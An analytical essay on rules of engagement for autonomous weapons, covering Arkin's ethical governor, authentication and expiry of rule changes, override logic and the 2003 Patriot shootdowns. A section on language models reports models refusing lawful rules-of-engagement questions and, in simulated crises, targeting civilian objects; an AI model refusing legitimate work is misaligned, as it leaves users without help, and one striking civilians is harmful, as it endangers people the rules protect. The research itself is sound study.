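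Human Rights Watch responded the same day, focusing less on approval levels than on the safeguards around them. Hegseth had removed senior military lawyers, replaced the top lawyers of the army, navy and air force, and abolished teams assigned to limit civilian harm. These changes matter more if permissions move down the chain, because commanders who no longer have to ask Washington depend more on their own staff's advice.

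*Hegseth's 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* accepted part of Hegseth's complaint, that overly bureaucratic rules can endanger troops and waste opportunities. But it argued that soldiers often object to rules because they are unclear or change too often, rather than because they are too strict. It proposed judging any reform by whether the new rules were clear and effective, not by how few limits they contained.

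A strike on a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab, during the American and Israeli bombing campaign, made the argument more serious. The New Republic reported that the strike killed at least 175 people. Satellite images suggested that the site had once been connected to a Revolutionary Guard naval base, but that a wall separated the two by 2016. If out-of-date information caused the strike, sending the decision to a more senior official would have helped only if that official's staff had checked newer images.

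As more facts about the school emerged, Hegseth softened his tone, according to The New York Times' *Pete Hegseth boasts of ‘maximum’ engagement from US in Iran* (2026). At a later briefing he still spoke of "maximum authority" but emphasised American precautions to protect civilians. In June Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, sent his commanders a memo on their duty to protect civilians. He wrote of adversaries who target schools, hospitals and places of worship: "We will never fight that way." His spokesman told Breaking Defense that the memo was a general reminder. Cooper could have tightened the rules on his own authority, but the memo appears to have restated an existing duty.

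The clearest reported change in commanders' own authority came in May, during a ceasefire with Iran. In a post reproduced in Newsit's *Axios* (2026), Axios reporter Barak Ravid, citing an American official, wrote that the rules had changed and American forces in the region could now strike immediate threats to ships crossing the Strait of Hormuz, such as fast boats or missile positions. The Yeshiva World's *Countdown to Conflict*, relaying a Fox News report, quoted officials who said that commanders could act without waiting for Iran to fire first if they saw missile launchers moving or missiles going onto their rails.

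Both accounts rely on unnamed officials, and neither includes the text of the new rules. But defending foreign merchant ships is collective self-defence under the standing rules, so at least part of the change probably needed approval from the President or the Secretary. The permission to strike moving launchers also depends on a broad definition of "imminent". The officials said a return to offensive operations remained a decision for President Trump and Iran's leaders. Yet American commanders on the scene now had the authority to order a strike on a launcher that had not fired, and such a strike could have ended the ceasefire.

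## Writing permissions and restrictions into a weapon's software

Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A captain whose orders do not cover a situation can rely on his training, ask a lawyer or radio his superior. Software can do none of this unless a designer has provided for it. Someone therefore has to decide in advance what the weapon will do when its rules require an attack, forbid one or do not mention the target.

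Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the first detailed attempt to put rules of engagement into a lethal robot, with support from the United States Army Research Office. The Mobile Robot Lab's web page on the project, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment (ARO)*, describes the project's aim as "an artificial conscience" for robots, based on limits from sources such as the Geneva Conventions and rules of engagement.

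Arkin set out the design in a 2007 report. In its conclusion, which Schneier (2008) quoted in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, Arkin called his first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision". In *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009) described a prototype of the component that applies the rules. They named it after the governor that keeps a steam engine within safe limits.

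A program called the behavioural controller chooses the robot's actions from moment to moment, and the governor checks any proposal to use lethal force before it reaches the weapons. The governor does not look for targets itself. It can allow the attack, change the weapon or the release point, or block the attack. After a block, the robot in the prototype continues its mission. The governor also reports which rule prevented the attack, so that the planning software or a human commander can look for an alternative.

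### How the governor stores a rule

Arkin and colleagues call each stored rule a constraint, and the prototype has seven fields for each one. Their example is a rule that protects cultural sites.

| Field | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition or obligation | Prohibition |
| Origin | The source of the rule | Laws of war |
| Active | Whether the rule applies on this mission | Active |
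| Brief description | A short label for people to read | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | The law or rule of engagement in words | A ban on attacking cultural property, including religious buildings |
| Classification | A class that sets the order of checking | Not filled in |
| Logical form | The condition that triggers the rule | The system has identified the target AND the target is near a cultural landmark |

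The software acts on the logical form, the type and the active flag. The descriptions are there to show an operator why the governor allowed or blocked an attack.

In this example the law forbids attacks on the cultural property itself, but the coded rule is wider and blocks an attack on any identified target near it. A programmer also has to choose a distance that counts as "near". If he chooses 500 metres instead of 100, he restricts the robot just as a commander would by issuing a supplemental measure.

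The governor stores constraints that last from one mission to the next in long-term memory, and those for the current mission in short-term memory. In the design diagram, long-term memory contains the law of war and the Standing Rules of Engagement (SROE), all as prohibitions. Short-term memory contains the mission's rules, which may be prohibitions or obligations.

This arrangement sorts rules by how long they last, whereas the American instruction sorts supplemental measures by who may authorise them. A permission that only the Secretary of Defense can give and a restriction that any task force commander can impose would both go into short-term memory. Neither record would show the level at which the rule was authorised, because the origin field separates the law from rules of engagement but does not identify the commander who issued the rule.

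The governor also has no type for permissions. It stores the SROE only as a list of prohibitions on the robot, so neither memory contains their permissive baseline. Staff would have to rewrite the measure "attacks on enemy convoys are authorised" as an obligation before loading it, and the corresponding rule in the prototype reads "Enemy convoys must be engaged."

### The test before firing

The governor needs facts in a form it can match against its rules. The robot's perceptual system assigns each possible target to a class, such as combatant or non-combatant, with a degree of certainty. Before the mission, planners set the minimum certainty for each class. Each time the controller proposes an action, an evidence module combines that action with the perceptual results, maps and mission data to produce simple statements, such as "Target Within Killzone".

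The governor then works through five steps:

1. It checks that the robot has authority to use lethal force, that military necessity exists and that a person has assumed responsibility.
2. It checks that the identification of the target is certain enough.
3. It checks the active prohibitions, and blocks the attack if any of them applies.
4. It checks the active obligations, and blocks the attack if none of them applies.
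5. It looks for a weapon and a release point that keep collateral damage within the limit, and blocks the attack if it finds none.

We can write the whole test as one condition:

Fire = A ∧ N ∧ R ∧ (λ ≥ τ) ∧ ¬(F₁ ∨ … ∨ Fₘ) ∧ (O₁ ∨ … ∨ Oₙ) ∧ D

∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". *A*, *N* and *R* stand for authority, necessity and responsibility. λ is the certainty of the identification, and τ is the minimum certainty that the planners set. Each *F* is a prohibition and each *O* is an obligation, and each is true when its logical form matches the facts. A single true prohibition stops the attack, and a single true obligation is enough for the fourth step. *D* is true if the search for an acceptable weapon and release point succeeds.

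The fifth step applies proportionality, the ban on excessive harm to civilians. The prototype replaces a commander's judgment of what is excessive with a table and a search. Each target has a military necessity score from 1 to 5, and the table sets the maximum collateral damage for each score.

| Military necessity | Most collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
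| 5 | High |

The program starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. For each release point that would work, it checks the prohibitions again and estimates the damage to buildings and the number of casualties. It keeps the release point with the lowest total. If that total is within the limit, the program chooses the weapon. If not, it tries the next most effective weapon, and it blocks the attack if no weapon qualifies.

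Arkin and colleagues made up the figures for their simulated aircraft. Against a small convoy, a GBU-12 bomb was rated 90 per cent effective and could harm non-combatants within 2,000 feet. A Hellfire missile was rated 20 per cent effective, with a radius of 20 feet, and a chain gun 2 per cent effective, with a radius of 1 foot.

This procedure finds the least harmful way to use the most effective weapon that passes, which is not always the least harmful attack. If a bomb would cause low collateral damage and a missile none, the program picks the bomb whenever the table allows low damage. There may be good reason to choose the bomb, since the missile would probably fail. But the order in which the program tries its weapons then decides how much risk and lost effect to accept for the sake of civilians, a question that soldiers and politicians argued over for years during the war in Afghanistan.

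The table matters as much as the list of constraints, because changing it can tighten or loosen the rules while the list stays the same. A commander who wanted to tighten the rules as General McChrystal did could lower the table's limits. Someone could just as easily loosen the rules by raising every target's score to 5.

### Two simulated missions

Arkin and colleagues described two tests in detail. In both, a simulated drone flew a set path in search of enemy forces, which it was allowed to attack only inside two "kill zones". It carried four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs. The targets had a necessity score of 2, so the table allowed only low collateral damage. The researchers set the behavioural controller to attack every enemy target it identified, which gave the governor attacks to block.

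In the first test, the drone found enemy fighters attending a funeral in a cemetery. The controller ordered an attack, but the governor blocked it because of the prohibition on targets near cultural landmarks. The scene resembles a real case from September 2006, when the American military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral, according to the Associated Press. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan used that case to test a related program in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*.

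The second test placed an enemy convoy between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. No prohibition covered the convoy, and the rule on engaging convoys applied, so the decision depended on the search for an acceptable release point. The program rejected a point from which a GBU-12 would have damaged the hospital. It selected another that spared both buildings and kept expected casualties low, although people in the taxi might die.

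The tests showed that the program followed its rules when it was given correct identifications and a map of the protected sites. The weapon data and damage limits were hypothetical. Arkin and colleagues reported no error rates or comparisons with human crews. They acknowledged that the design depends on reliable identification of targets in battle, which they expected to become possible but did not demonstrate.

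Even in the simple cemetery case, someone had to decide beforehand that a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. The full text of the constraint lists historic monuments and buildings dedicated to religion, art, science or charitable purposes, but not burial grounds. If that person had decided otherwise, the program would have applied no cultural prohibition, and only the other checks could have protected the fighters at the funeral.

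### When no rule mentions the target

Arkin and colleagues argue that a robot should use lethal force only when a rule obliges it to, not whenever the rules permit it. They accept that permission alone could conceivably be enough, but they ask for an obligation to ensure accountability. If every attack needs a specific obligation, the operator can read the list of obligations before launch and see exactly what the robot will attack.

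A missing obligation therefore means no attack, so the governor has a restrictive baseline where the SROE have a permissive one.

Suppose an armed drone is patrolling a valley where American forces are fighting an enemy that the appropriate authority has declared hostile. The Americans' mission is to stop attacks from the valley, and the drone's rules require it to engage enemy mortars. The brigade commander has also created a no-fire area around a pumping station that supplies a town. No rule mentions the trailers the enemy uses to relay radio messages. We assume that every identification is certain, all the targets are in the kill zone, and collateral damage would be low. The last column of the table shows what an officer with an ordinary, remotely piloted drone could do in the same situation.

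| Target | Prohibition applies? | Obligation applies? | Governor | Officer under the SROE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortar in an open field | No | Yes | Lets the attack through | May attack |
| Mortar beside the pumping station | Yes | Yes | Blocks the attack | May not attack for the mission |
| Radio trailer in an open field | No | No | Blocks the attack | May attack |

The radio trailer shows the difference in defaults. It is a lawful target, and destroying it would serve the mission, so the officer needs no further approval to attack it, whereas the robot would need a new rule. If the trailer is directing the mortars, people could die because of the delay, but if it turns out to belong to a television crew, the robot's default will have prevented a disaster.

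The officer *may* attack the mortar in the field, but he may also wait and follow its crew back to their ammunition store. The governor does not make that choice, and a proposed attack that passes all the tests goes ahead unless a human operator stops it. By rewriting permissions as obligations, the designers made the robot more cautious about targets that no rule covers, but less able to hold back from targets that a rule does cover. A different planning program could propose fewer attacks, but that restraint would come from outside the governor.

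The default also protects only against missing permissions. If the order to engage mortars never reaches the drone, none of the *O* terms can be true, so the drone cannot fire. But if the brigade commander's no-fire message is lost, the corresponding *F* term is missing, and nothing at the third step prevents an attack beside the pumping station. The search for an acceptable weapon might still prevent it, but that search counts casualties and damaged structures, not families left without water. An officer who missed the same message would also be free to attack, but he might see people queuing with buckets and ask questions.

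So lost messages can still cause harm under a restrictive baseline. A force that wanted to rely on the default would have to make sure that every restriction had arrived, for instance by keeping the drone's weapons locked until the drone confirmed that it had the latest numbered message.

### Hostile intent, exceptions and conflicts

A programmer could easily add the statement "Target Has Shown Hostile Intent" to the governor's vocabulary, but it is hard to decide when the statement is true. Under the American rules, that depends on all the facts known at the time, and the governor's logic does not help to weigh them.

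The way soldiers are trained suggests why a definition of hostile intent is not enough. In 2004 Berger and colleagues wrote that the Army had little doctrine on how to train soldiers in the rules, and they recommended acting out scenes. In one, a paramilitary group walks up to a checkpoint peacefully, grows agitated and may eventually start shooting. In others, the threat rises from insults to spitting, and then to an attack with a knife or a gun. Soldiers learn to recognise hostile intent from many graded examples. Engineers could train software in a similar way, but Arkin ruled out that kind of opaque machine learning for the parts of the robot that apply the rules.

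Even pocket cards, which state the rules in simplified form, call for judgements that are hard to write into software. Berger and colleagues reprint a June 1999 card for NATO-led troops in Kosovo. It allowed a soldier to open fire on someone who aimed a weapon at him "or otherwise demonstrates an intent to imminently attack". A camera might detect a raised rifle, but no one can list everything that "otherwise" covers. The card also allowed fire at a person "deliberately driving a vehicle at you", so the soldier or the software would have to distinguish an attacker from a driver whose brakes had failed.

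Arkin's design avoids some of these cases. A robot does not have to protect itself, so Arkin and colleagues want it programmed to put civilian lives ahead of its own survival. It can hold its fire while a car approaches, when a frightened sentry might shoot. But they leave open the possibility that robots will defend nearby soldiers, and a robot with that task has to judge intent, as a sentry does.

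Exceptions cause trouble even when the facts are clear. Suppose the mortar beside the pumping station starts shelling an American patrol. The brigade commander's no-fire area does not limit the patrol's right to unit self-defence. A human officer learns this in training, so the commander need not repeat it in each order. The governor has only the coded rule. If the rule's logical form is "target within no-fire area", the governor blocks an attack on the mortar even though the patrol is under fire.

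The translator could write "target within no-fire area AND NOT attacking friendly forces" instead. He would have to add the same exception to every other restriction on the mission and decide what it covers. A wide exception could cancel much of the restriction, since force that impedes the mission counts as a hostile act, while a narrow one might leave soldiers without help that the standing rules entitle them to.

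Some exceptions depend on a commander's approval. The Kosovo card forbade attacks on purely civilian or religious property unless someone was using it for military purposes or "engagement is authorized by the commander". A card for American troops in Albania two months earlier barred them from entering a mosque unless the mission required it and their commander directed it. To apply such a rule, software would need information on whether approval had been given and by whom. The governor could store the statement "Commander Has Approved", but it could not check that the right commander had given approval.

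Following drafting advice meant for soldiers can make rules harder to translate into software. Berger and colleagues told lawyers to avoid qualified language on cards or, where they could not, to put the qualification in a separate sentence. This helps a tired soldier, but a programmer who turns each sentence into its own constraint may separate a prohibition from its exception. The governor will then apply the prohibition even when the exception should apply.

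The governor resolves conflicts between rules by letting any prohibition override any obligation. This matches the American practice of letting a restriction override an approval, and it prevents deadlock when an order to engage mortars conflicts with a no-fire area. But the governor does not check whether the person who issued the prohibition had the authority to do so. If a combatant commander has withheld the power to create no-fire areas, one created by a brigade commander is invalid. A staff officer might notice this, but the software would keep enforcing the no-fire area. The program also does not alert anyone if nine headquarters have each added a sensible prohibition and together left the drone with almost nothing it may attack.

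According to Arkin and colleagues, the social scientist Perri 6 assumed that designers would program rules of engagement into machines and expect the machines to set them aside only in certain emergencies. They reject that idea because it would be unclear who was responsible when a machine broke a rule. In their view, only a human being should make the decision to break one.

### Who answers for a mistake

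The philosopher Andreas Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for a problem that goes beyond any particular rule. If a machine learns from experience, its operator can no longer predict what it will do. It seems unjust to blame the operator for actions he could neither foresee nor control, yet there may be nobody else to blame.

Arkin and colleagues reply that their governor doesn't learn in the way Matthias worried about. Its rules are explicit, so people can read them. One component may adjust the constraints based on experience, but never during a mission, and the operator must receive an explanation of every change before the next launch. They quote Matthias's concession that when a machine stores its facts and rules as symbols, "we can always check the stored information" and correct it.

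This is a good answer for the rules, but it leaves out the perceptual system, which the governor relies on for every fact. Suppose a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, classifies a shepherd as a combatant with 97 per cent certainty. The governor may then apply a readable rule to the wrong man. The operator could have inspected every constraint beforehand and found nothing to warn him of the error.

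The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that fully autonomous weapons are unethical because someone must be responsible for a possible war crime, and holding the commanding officer responsible would be unjust. Arkin and colleagues answer that armed forces already use weapons with some autonomy, such as cruise missiles and the Phalanx gun that defends ships, which people do not generally consider unethical. They also propose to assign responsibility before launch. A program they call the responsibility advisor shows the operator each obligation in plain language, with the reasons for it. The operator must accept the obligations one by one and then type his name.

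They would also hold responsible the people who write the rules and those who translate them into code, and they cite Martins on the damage that badly conveyed rules can do. A translator who forgets the self-defence exception to a no-fire area may do as much harm as an officer who forgets to brief his platoon.

Arkin and colleagues tried the advisor on two missions, with an experimenter playing a naive user. One was the Taliban funeral, and the other re-enacted video footage in which an Apache helicopter crew shot three men and the pilot was then told to kill the one who was wounded. The advisor displayed the relevant duties and prohibitions in both cases. Arkin and colleagues left it to later experiments to test whether people who had seen such warnings would obey the law more often.

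*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), a book chapter, sides with Arkin against Sparrow in arguing that any gap in accountability comes from institutions' choices and not from the technology. It also warns that confidence scores and procedural checks can become a "moral car wash", which lets leaders feel that an act of violence was technically authorised and not their own. A checklist could have that effect. An operator who has clicked through thirty obligations in two minutes has accepted responsibility on paper, but may feel it less than a pilot who chose the target himself.

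*Crimes of Dispassion* disputes supporters' claim that autonomous weapons will make the battlefield more ethical. It places the weapons in a history of systematic killing that has degraded both the people targeted and those who do the killing. Even if Arkin's governor never made a mistake, it would not answer this objection, because it tests one attack at a time and the objection is to the whole practice.

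### Formal plans and language models

Later work has also moved rule-checking from the moment of attack to mission planning. The Autonomous Vehicle Command Language is a human-readable format for describing what an uncrewed vehicle should do. Software can translate a mission written in it into the Mission Execution Ontology, a formal vocabulary of actions and constraints. A computer can then query the translated plan to prove that the mission makes sense and respects its ethical constraints. This check can reveal that a route crosses a no-fire area before the vehicle leaves its base. However, it covers only the constraints that someone has written down, and it cannot predict whether a particular driver will mean harm.

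Large language models, which are trained on huge collections of text, can accept rules of engagement in ordinary English, so no one has to convert each rule into logic. But an operator cannot read a rule on warning shots inside a model as he could read one of Arkin's constraints, so researchers have to test how the models behave.

In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested what language models know about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. They had three families of language models turn passages from American documents on these subjects into multiple-choice questions with three options each. After removing near-duplicates and checking the rest by hand, they had 519 questions in 12 categories. They tested 21 models and published average scores for 20, which ranged from 81.1 to 95.4 per cent. Guessing would give about 33 per cent.

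Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o scored highest on average but still missed about one question in twenty. Most of the models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, partly because Johns and colleagues wanted some that could run on equipment in the field. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the best current systems would do.

The questions are also easier than decisions in the field. One is about how much force troops may use after identifying hostile intent, and the correct answer closely follows the standing rules. But the hostile intent is given in the question, and recognising it is the hardest part of a sentry's job. Another question, in the category on accurate reporting, is about a senior officer's financial disclosure and has nothing to do with force.

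Some models failed by refusing to answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku and LLaMA 3 8B refused questions about weapons control status, and Johns and colleagues suspect that words like "engage" triggered the models' safety filters. DeepSeek R1 refused questions in nine categories. Refusals were rare overall, but a staff officer who asks whether a measure permits an attack and gets no answer still doesn't know what the rules allow. The governor at least treats missing permission as a definite instruction not to fire.

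A model that knows the rules may still break them. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises, set in three regions of the world, in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 acted over several turns. All three models targeted civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. GPT-4o was among the best at choosing the right answer in the other study, yet it broke the principle behind that answer in these simulations. The two studies set different tasks, so their percentages are not directly comparable, but anyone who wanted to use a model to apply rules of engagement would need both kinds of test.

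The computer inside a weapon imposes further limits. *WARBENCH* (2026), a test of nine leading models on military decisions, found that closed models, which only their developers can run, systematically outperformed those that anyone can download. Reliability also depended on how far engineers had compressed a model to fit its hardware, and on how much incoming information was missing or degraded. A small drone under radio jamming could not count on reaching a large model in a distant data centre, so it would need a compressed one on board, and its sensor data and messages might be incomplete.

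None of this work gives approval authority the role it has in the American instruction. The categories that Johns and colleagues name cover hostile intent, proportionality, detainees and mission-specific constraints, among other matters, but not who may authorise a measure. Drinkall's four metrics count civilian and dual-use targets and estimate civilian casualties, so the results would be the same whether or not the Secretary of Defense had given the model permission. Arkin's governor requires authority to use lethal force before it applies any rule, but it treats that authority as a single yes or no for the whole mission.

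To represent the division of authority, each stored measure would need extra fields for the commander who issued it, the lowest level that may issue it, and any superior who has withheld it. The software could then apply another test before it added a measure to the active rules:

Valid = (issuer's level ≥ level required) ∧ ¬withheld ∧ still in force

If the sample message is a reliable guide, a request for pepper spray under measure 110 needs a combatant commander's approval. If a file contained the right words but named a brigade commander as the issuer, the software would reject it and the spray would stay locked. The software would accept the same brigade commander's ban on pepper spray, because a restriction requires a lower level of authority. It would therefore have to determine whether a measure permits or restricts before it could check for the right approval. The wording alone is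 not enough to determine this, as the rules on pepper spray and mortars at the food store showed.

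## Who may change an autonomous weapon's rules

An autonomous weapon that receives new rules in the field must check the issuer's level of authority, whether the message is genuine, where and for how long the rules apply, and who may cancel them. The American instruction was written for people and sets no such requirements for software. The requirements in the table below are inferences from the instruction's division of authority, and no official source states them as a set.

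| Change to the weapon's rules | Who may make it | What the software checks | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a permission | An authority with power over that act | Signature, authority, scope and expiry | Keep the old rules and report the message |
| Add a restriction | Any commander in the weapon's chain of command | That the sender is in the chain | Hold the affected attacks briefly and ask a person |
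| Lift a restriction | The commander who issued it, or a superior | That the sender holds one of those posts | Keep the restriction |

A permission needs the strongest proof that it is genuine, because a forged one could get people killed. A digital signature could provide that proof. It is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. The key should belong to the commander's post, so that a commander who leaves loses the power to sign.

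An officer needs authority over an autonomous weapon, as well as seniority, to change its rules. The head of Southern Command outranks every brigade commander in the Middle East but has no authority over a drone assigned to Central Command. The software therefore needs a current record of which command the drone is assigned to, and someone has to update that record whenever the drone is reassigned.

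A planned reorganisation could make it harder to tell who may change an autonomous weapon's rules. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that planners want it to start work by 1 October 2027, although a new combatant command needs approval from Congress. The command's approved mission covers building and sustaining uncrewed forces and delivering "persistent combat power". It is therefore unclear whether the new command's commander or the regional commander would sign permissions for a drone on loan to a region.

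### Scope, expiry and cancellation

A permission should also state which targets it covers, in what area and until when. Rules for human forces often have no expiry date. Under the instruction that the Department of Defense released, the standing policies apply until someone rescinds them, and the 2005 edition kept existing mission rules that the Secretary had approved in effect unless otherwise noted. The Marines in Beirut were still under peacetime rules after the peace had ended, but they could at least see that the situation had changed. A drone using last month's permission checks only whether a target fits it, not whether the circumstances behind the permission still hold.

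A restriction needs less authority than a permission, so the software should accept one from any commander in the chain. The software should still require some proof of who sent it, because an enemy could otherwise disarm a whole fleet by broadcasting false no-fire areas. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) addresses this kind of interference by ordering national security agencies to make sure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that American forces depend on.

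The rule for restrictions is harder to apply when a superior has withheld a brigade commander's power to create no-fire areas. The superior may have had good reason, but the brigade commander may have just seen a school bus. The drone should obey the restriction and alert both headquarters at once, because people can lift a bad restriction in minutes but can't undo an attack.

Lifting a restriction loosens the rules, so it needs more authority than imposing one. A battalion commander may create a no-fire area of his own, but he must not be able to remove one that his brigade commander has put around a pumping station. The brigade commander's successor and the division commander can remove it. Removing it should restore only what the other rules already allow. A drone that had no permission to attack near the pumping station before the restriction was imposed should have none after it is lifted.

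Some technical changes to an autonomous weapon also change its rules of engagement. Lowering the certainty required to classify a person as a combatant from 95 per cent to 90 permits attacks that the software used to block. So does installing a new version of the target-recognition program. A contractor could make either change during routine maintenance. The White House memorandum forbids companies to modify such systems materially without the government's knowledge and approval, but a procurement office could give that approval. If a change lets the weapon attack more targets, the approval should come from an authority that can authorise those attacks.

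The weapon should record every change, with the sender, the time and the entry that it replaces. Orders can easily end up in several versions, and *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported one such replacement in November. A staff officer can throw away the old copy, but two versions of a permission in a drone's memory might both look valid. Automatic reports up the chain of command would also fulfil the existing duty to notify the Secretary of restrictions, and would let a headquarters see when too many restrictions had accumulated.

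### A permission arrives and a restriction does not

Suppose an armed drone is patrolling the valley from the earlier example, where the enemy relays radio messages from trailers. At 14:00 the task force commander signs a permission to attack the trailers until 18:00. The drone checks the signature and loads the rule. At 14:10 enemy jamming cuts the link. At 14:20 the brigade commander learns that a television crew has parked a similar trailer beside a village and forbids attacks within a kilometre of it, but the drone never receives the order.

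A restrictive baseline gives no protection here because the drone already has permission to attack. If nothing else limits it, the drone may attack the television crew at any time until 18:00, 3 hours and 40 minutes after the brigade commander forbade it.

The drone could instead stop attacking as soon as it loses contact. This would protect the television crew, but it would also let anyone with a jammer switch off the drone's weapons. A compromise is to let permissions lapse when the drone has heard nothing from headquarters for a set time. The period of danger is then:

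Danger = max(0, min(L + N, E) − R)

*L* is the time when the link failed, *N* is how long the drone may act without contact, *E* is the time when the permission expires, and *R* is the time of the missing restriction. If *N* is 15 minutes, the drone may attack until 14:25 and the danger lasts 5 minutes. If *N* is 5 minutes, the permission expires at 14:15, before the brigade commander issues his order, so there is no danger.

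The restriction can only go missing if the commander sends it after the link has failed, so *R* is never earlier than *L*, and the danger never lasts longer than *N*. But jamming for longer than *N* always stops the attacks. Whoever approves the permission is choosing between these two risks, so he should also choose *N*. He might allow hours for attacks on warships far out at sea and only a minute or two near a village.

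A link can work well enough to carry a regular signal and still lose an order, so contact alone doesn't prove that the drone has every message. The American serial numbers don't fully solve this, because a missing number may belong to a message for another unit. The regular signal should therefore carry a short code computed from the complete list of rules that headquarters believes the drone has. If the drone computes a different code from its own list, it suspends its permissions and requests the missing entries.

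Restrictions should stay in force when the weapon loses contact. Another aircraft or a patrol with a short-range radio could relay a signed restriction without using the original link, because the signature proves who wrote it regardless of who delivers it.

### The operator's override

The operator may also want to overrule the weapon directly. In Arkin and colleagues' design for a lethal robot, two people, ideally the operator and his immediate superior, would have to send separate coded authorisations to make the robot fire when its ethical governor blocks it. The operator alone could stop the robot by withdrawing its permission to fire, at once and without reading an explanation first.

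Requiring two people to sign any change that loosens an autonomous weapon's rules follows the pattern of rules of engagement, where permitting an act takes more authority than restricting it. The second signature guards against one person's mistake or malice, but a sergeant and his lieutenant could together authorise an act that the rules reserve to the Secretary of Defense. The software would therefore also have to check that one of the signatories had the authority to permit the act.

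The logic of the override contains another trap. Arkin and colleagues combined the governor's answer with the operator's command through the function known as "exclusive or":

Final permission = Governor's permission ⊕ Override

The sign ⊕ gives "yes" when exactly one of its two inputs is "yes", so an override reverses the governor's output. Suppose the governor allows an attack on a convoy and the operator overrides it because he has seen children in the road. The result is "no". The convoy then reaches a hospital, and the governor's output changes to "no". If the override is still on, the result becomes "yes", and the override that the operator used to stop the attack now permits it.

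The two-key rule should prevent this, provided that the program checks for both keys again whenever the governor's answer changes. A safer design would have separate commands to enable and to stop:

Final permission = (Governor's permission ∨ Enable) ∧ ¬Stop

Here a stop command always wins, whatever the governor decides later.

Arkin and colleagues were uneasy about overrides that allow the system to fire. They drew on the philosopher Michael Walzer, who considered whether a leader might override the laws of war in the face of an "imminent catastrophe", and proposed that the system report any such override to military lawyers and international authorities. They also wrote that it might be wise to leave this kind of override out, so that the system could "only err on the side of not firing".

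The American rules strengthen the case for leaving out the override, since no commander may authorise an unlawful attack. If a rule of engagement prevents an attack, the operator can ask the right authority for signed permission. That leaves the override useful only when the governor applies a rule wrongly, for instance by enforcing a no-fire area while a patrol is under attack from inside it. In that case, the operator could take control and fire the weapon himself. Arkin and colleagues regard a robot under such control as an extension of the soldier, who takes full responsibility for what it does.

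### Free, tight and hold

Air defence provides real experience of people changing the rules of fast, partly automatic weapons. An incoming missile may leave a crew less than a minute, so commanders have reduced their main instructions to three weapons control orders, which American forces call weapons control statuses:

- *Weapons free*: crews may fire at any target that they have not positively identified as friendly.
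- *Weapons tight*: crews may fire only at targets that they have positively identified as hostile.
- *Weapons hold*: crews may fire only in self-defence or in response to a formal order.

Under "free" a crew may shoot down an unidentified aircraft, while under "tight" the crew must leave it alone. The two work like a permissive and a restrictive baseline, except that they apply when the crew doesn't know what the aircraft is, rather than when the orders don't cover a situation.

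In American joint operations, the area air defence commander, who answers to the joint force commander, normally sets the weapons control status and may delegate that power to regional commanders. A lower commander can generally impose a tighter status on his own units but not a looser one. The status can also vary with the kind of target, so a battery might be free to engage ballistic missiles but under "hold" for aeroplanes. This makes sense if most aeroplanes are friendly and all the missiles are hostile, but a battery that mistakes an aeroplane for a missile could then fire on a friendly aircraft.

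### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American system that can shoot down aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its crew can approve each engagement, or put it in an automatic mode in which it fires unless someone stops it.

On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The system had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars like the battery's own. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence.

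A British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, identified several contributing causes. The system's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world instead of those Iraq might have. The rules of engagement for such missiles were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified. The crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. The board also thought the device that identifies the Tornado as friendly had probably failed.

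On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down an American navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. American investigators concluded that the system had mistaken his aircraft for a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped to write American policy on autonomous weapons, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the unit was running the system in automatic mode but keeping its launchers on standby as a safeguard. In his account, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" when a missile seemed to be approaching. She meant to prepare them, but because the system was in automatic mode, it fired once they were ready.

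The Tornado's crew died mainly because one of the rules, the software's definition of an anti-radiation missile, was too broad. Whatever control order applied to aircraft that night, the battery's crew did not think they were shooting at an aircraft. Even "hold" would have left them free to defend themselves against a missile.

Poor communications made the mistake harder to catch. As far as the inquiry's findings show, though, the crew lacked information about the airspace rather than an order to hold fire. A limit on acting without contact, like those used for drones, would not have saved the Tornado unless it also suspended self-defence, and few commanders would accept that for a battery with soldiers in it.

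The F/A-18 case is a better example of failed execution. If Scharre's account is right, an officer removed the unit's restraint without meaning to authorise firing. The safeguard was to keep the launchers from being ready, so preparing them for a possible attack also removed the last barrier to firing. A restriction on an automatic weapon should block the shot itself and stay in force until someone deliberately lifts it.

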